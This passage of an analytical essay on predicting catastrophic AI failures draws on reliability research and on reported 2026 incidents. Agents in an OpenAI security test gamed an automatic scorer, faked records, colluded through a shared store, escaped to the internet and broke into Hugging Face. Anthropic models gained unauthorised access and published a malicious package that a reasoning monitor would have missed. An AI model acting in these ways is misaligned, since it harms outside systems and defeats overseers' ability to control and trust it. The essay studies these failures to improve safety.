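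The evidence on coupling is mixed. When agents read the same conversation, an error can reach all of them within three messages, and a person would have little time to step in. Changes to code can stay open for days, so a reviewer can still stop a faulty one, although an agent may respond to a failed test without any engineer seeing it. Serving software can be even more loosely coupled. The company running it can often send a request to another server, and in Microsoft's case most failures stayed at one endpoint. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the two TPU bugs did not affect customers who used it through Amazon or Google. Using several kinds of chip loosens the coupling but makes the system more complex, because engineers have to adapt and test the software for each one.

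None of these studies measured coupling in the same systems over several years, so they can't show whether it has tightened since 2021. Researchers could measure it by recording how long another program takes to act on an agent's output, and what share of these actions a person approves first. Both depend on how a company deploys its agents. For example, requiring a person's approval before agents delete data loosens the coupling at that point, even if the model stays the same.

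Perrow's remedy of modularity is also open to dispute for AI systems. Xing and Lin advise against rigid boundaries between layers because they can hide dependencies, and recommend monitoring several layers at once. But boundaries also stop failures from spreading, as Microsoft's separate endpoints did in most incidents. The two aims are compatible if boundaries make it hard for faults to spread but still let engineers observe what happens on both sides.

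## What this implies for predicting catastrophic AI failures

Premise 5 is that AI systems share the features of complex software, so their catastrophic failures will be hard to predict in the same way. The evidence in the previous section supports only part of this comparison. The inference also assumes that AI catastrophes, like outages, will be accidents that nobody is trying to cause. Many researchers instead expect the worst failures to come from a capable AI system that steadily pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

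### Accidents or wrong goals

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical accident in which an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. A system with a wrong goal would instead be dangerous because it is competent. It might try to gain power or avoid being shut down, since both would help it achieve almost any goal.

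The two views lead to different expectations about warning signs.

| | If catastrophes resemble accidents | If a capable system pursues a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a task | The errors vary between attempts | The outcome is wrong in the same way each time |
| Small failures beforehand | Many, of different kinds | Perhaps none, if the system behaves well whenever someone might catch it |
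| Comparing several copies | Reveals many of the errors | Reveals few, because the copies share the goal |

A model's wrong goal can be visible to its developers. Developers train models by rewarding good results, but a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers who reward this by mistake teach the model to do it again. Because the behaviour starts in training, they have a chance to notice it there.

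### Splitting errors into bias and variance

To find out which kind of failure today's models tend towards, Hägele and colleagues gave models the same question many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. In these terms, a model's error-incoherence over all the questions is

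error-incoherence = (sum of variances) / (sum of errors).

For coding tasks, they scored each automated test 1 if the model's code passed and 0 if it failed, then measured the mean squared distance from a perfect score. Suppose three agents each make many attempts at a task with ten tests.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the same two tests every time | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
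| Fails two tests every time, chosen at random | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Fails each test on 1% of attempts | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |

The best of these agents has the highest error-incoherence, a measure of what kind of errors a model makes, not how often it makes them.

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about how an AI system should behave. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

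Their firmest result is that the longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. But when the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Length itself may therefore not be the cause. A model might reason for longer on attempts in which its reasoning has already gone wrong.

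The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

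Averaging answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. At that rate, averaging 16 attempts would cut the second agent's error from 0.20 to 0.05 but would not help the first agent at all. Bias limits the benefit of redundant copies of a model much as β, the share of common failures, limits the benefit of redundant servers. Averaging also does little for an agent that acts in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

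### What error-incoherence does not measure

Critics objected that the original version of the paper called this measure just "incoherence", which suggests a system without stable goals. A chess program that plays very well but makes one random blunder in a thousand games has an error-incoherence close to 100%, even though it consistently plays to win. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question scores zero, although it has no goal. Varied behaviour can also be part of a good plan, as when a poker player bluffs at random.

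Another objection is that bias can come from a lack of ability. A small model that always gets the same sum wrong has a large bias, but not necessarily a wrong goal. Critics also thought the summary of the paper overstated the results on model size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as size increased in most of the experiments.

The researchers conceded part of this. One wrote that the term "incoherence" had caused confusion and that a more exact name would be consistency of errors across samples. They changed the term to "error-incoherence" in the paper, explained in an accompanying article that the measure is separate from the overall error rate, and now describe its relationship with model size as inconsistent. They also agreed they had overstated some implications, especially for systems far more capable than people.

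They defended the main idea by arguing that AI companies train models to make fewer errors without particular attention to how the remaining errors divide into bias and variance, so it is worth measuring which part shrinks faster. They also argued that the errors of a deceptive system with a wrong goal would count as bias, because the system would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome.

That last reply holds only if the tests include situations where the system acts on its goal. If it behaves well in every test and badly only afterwards, the tests will not detect its bias. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks did not meaningfully reward the wrong behaviour. They warn that if a developer rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore some evidence that models on long tasks will often fail erratically, but they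 do not cover reward hacking, which was central to the most serious known incident involving AI agents.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Over several days, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers.

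With OpenAI's permission, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

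Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way. OpenAI writes in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as any given one of the others.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing score in a way OpenAI had not intended.

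There is good evidence of interaction. OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that worked persistently for a long time, and messages from other agents. Once one agent had shown that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of active agents taking part rose quickly from about 20% to more than 90%. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and together the agents achieved things that a single agent probably could not have.

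The evidence of goal-directed behaviour is just as good. Hundreds of agents worked towards the same goal for days, divided the work and looked for another approach when one approach was blocked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the group to cheat. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that models cheated more often as training went on and were sometimes rewarded for exploiting their environment.

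The agents' training and the impossible tasks explain what they were trying to do in the incident, and their communication explains how far they got. The incident resembles neither an accident caused by a distracted power plant operator nor the work of a system with a secret long-term plan. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to fake the records of their actions, but in the cases they saw, the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people.

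This account has limitations. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they write that any removals important to their conclusions are noted in it. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model.

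### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. OpenAI's own report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the shared store |
| 12 and 13 May | Agents start leaving messages for one another in the store |
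| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | The agents' activity makes the store unavailable, and staff discover that someone has gained administrator-level control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests after making repairs |
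| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July, although other staff had seen some of them. Vaughan described a similar gap between engineers and senior managers at NASA.

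Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were, and similar alerts may not have led to incidents. Nobody could have predicted on 7 July that Hugging Face would be the victim. But agents had already misused the shared store several times, so OpenAI had good reason to expect them to try again. The general danger was therefore predictable, which counts against the strongest form of premise 5.

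### Audits that gave no warning

Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour before release, but these audits can miss serious problems. Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

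The instructions in each test described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the Claude Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. But when researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. An investigator who read only what the model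 wrote could have mistaken a failure of the model for an accident.

The audits missed this because Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The incidents occurred in seven test runs, and Anthropic found no others as serious when it searched about 481 million records, a rate of about one in 69 million. But when researchers imitated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The failure was rare because those conditions seldom occurred, so running more ordinary tests would have done little to reveal it.

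Anthropic looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning in its training but did not find a single one. It found that the behaviour had become less common in its production models over time and that additional alignment training reduced it.

### Where the software analogy breaks

*Complex Systems for AI Safety* (Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, 2022) argues that AI models, the companies that build them and the research community are all complex systems, so studying their parts separately is not enough. It recommends paying attention to broad influences such as safety culture and competitive pressure, and pursuing many lines of research because nobody can tell in advance which will work. The 2026 incidents support much of this advice, since impossible tasks, a shared store and slow escalation all contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. But AI models also differ from ordinary software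 in ways that affect prediction.

An agent can look for a way through a system's defences, whereas an ordinary fault does not. Suppose a system has three defences and each lets through one in 100 kinds of request. If a faulty program sends requests at random and the gaps are independent, the probabilities multiply, and one request in a million gets past all three. An agent that can test the defences one at a time and remember what works needs at most 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. In early July, OpenAI closed the gaps that agents had already used, but agents found others within two days of the tests resuming.

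Copies of a model also share its flaws. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on one internal research model, so nearly all of them shared any tendency that model had. Servers that run the same code also share flaws, but unlike servers, agents can recruit one another. A program that supervises a model can make the same mistake as the model. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

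Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. In Anthropic's imitation of the incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The rate fell between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it could also rise in a new version. When ordinary software is updated, engineers can usually read which lines changed, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in that way.

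AI failures are easier to study than air crashes in one respect, because investigators can restart a model from any point in a recorded incident and see what happens when a detail changes. Anthropic reran an incident in which an internal research model had attacked a real system, then stopped when it realised the system was real. In most of the reruns, the model continued the attack. Someone who judged it by the original run alone would have thought it much safer than it was.

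### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test with no failures in *n* attempts puts only an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test by measuring how close the model came to failing. For each query (a question or instruction sent to the model), they estimate the probability that it produces a particular harmful behaviour. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts will probably look safe if it is tested once, but it is a much greater risk than one that produces it once in a million.

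Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries. As the number of queries grows, the probability that the worst one causes a failure tends to rise regularly enough for developers to extrapolate. In the method's formula, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of this probability by the same factor. For example, a developer might test 1,000 queries and find the first two values in the table.

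| Number of queries | Probability that the worst query produces the behaviour | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) | −6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | −4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) | −2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) | −1.78 |

The logarithm shrinks by a third at each step. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test.

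Researchers tested the method on Claude models, using queries designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. It also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but a model's answers to such questions may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

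Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Companies process billions of queries a day, so a real forecast would have to extrapolate much further. They also assume that users' queries resemble those in the test. A forecast based on Anthropic's earlier security exercises would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because none of those exercises had the conditions that produced it.

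The calculation of total risk also treats each answer as a separate event. At OpenAI, one agent's success drew in hundreds of others, so adding up the risks of isolated agents would have underestimated how large an attack could become. Adding up individual risks would also miss the tipping points in the earlier model of how errors spread between agents.

### Near misses and staged release

Developers can also count near misses, such as attempts to leave a test environment. These are far more common than break-ins, so a trend shows up sooner. OpenAI's review of one training run found that the model probed systems outside its task more and more often as training continued. OpenAI measured this only after the incident, but a developer that tracked these probes during training could have seen the increase beforehand.

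The count of near misses is useful only if developers also know what share of attempts succeed. If agents try to escape 200 times a month and 1% of attempts succeed, the developer can expect two escapes a month. If a more capable model makes the same number of attempts and 5% succeed, the developer can expect ten. A monitor that misses some attempts makes the estimate too low, and a system that waits for a good opportunity may make no attempts until one comes. Near misses are therefore a better guide to reckless or reward-seeking behaviour than to a carefully concealed goal.

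Investigating near misses can show whether they have a common origin. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, and the developer may be training another model by then.

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a small group first and expands access only if the results are acceptable. It can use each stage to forecast the next and then check the forecast. If the first 10,000 queries produce ten times as many harmful answers as expected, the company can stop before it reaches a million queries. Staged release also partly addresses the problem of unrepresentative tests, because the queries come from real users.

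However, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic all took place during testing, and OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack, so stages that begin with the first customers would have come too late. A company would have to apply the same limits to its internal tests. For example, it could start with a few agents and little computing time, and add more only after staff have examined what the first agents did. Small tests can still miss failures that depend on scale. Ten agents with separate tasks might never find one another's messages, but with tens of thousands of agents, an exchange can start if only a few find the messages and reply.
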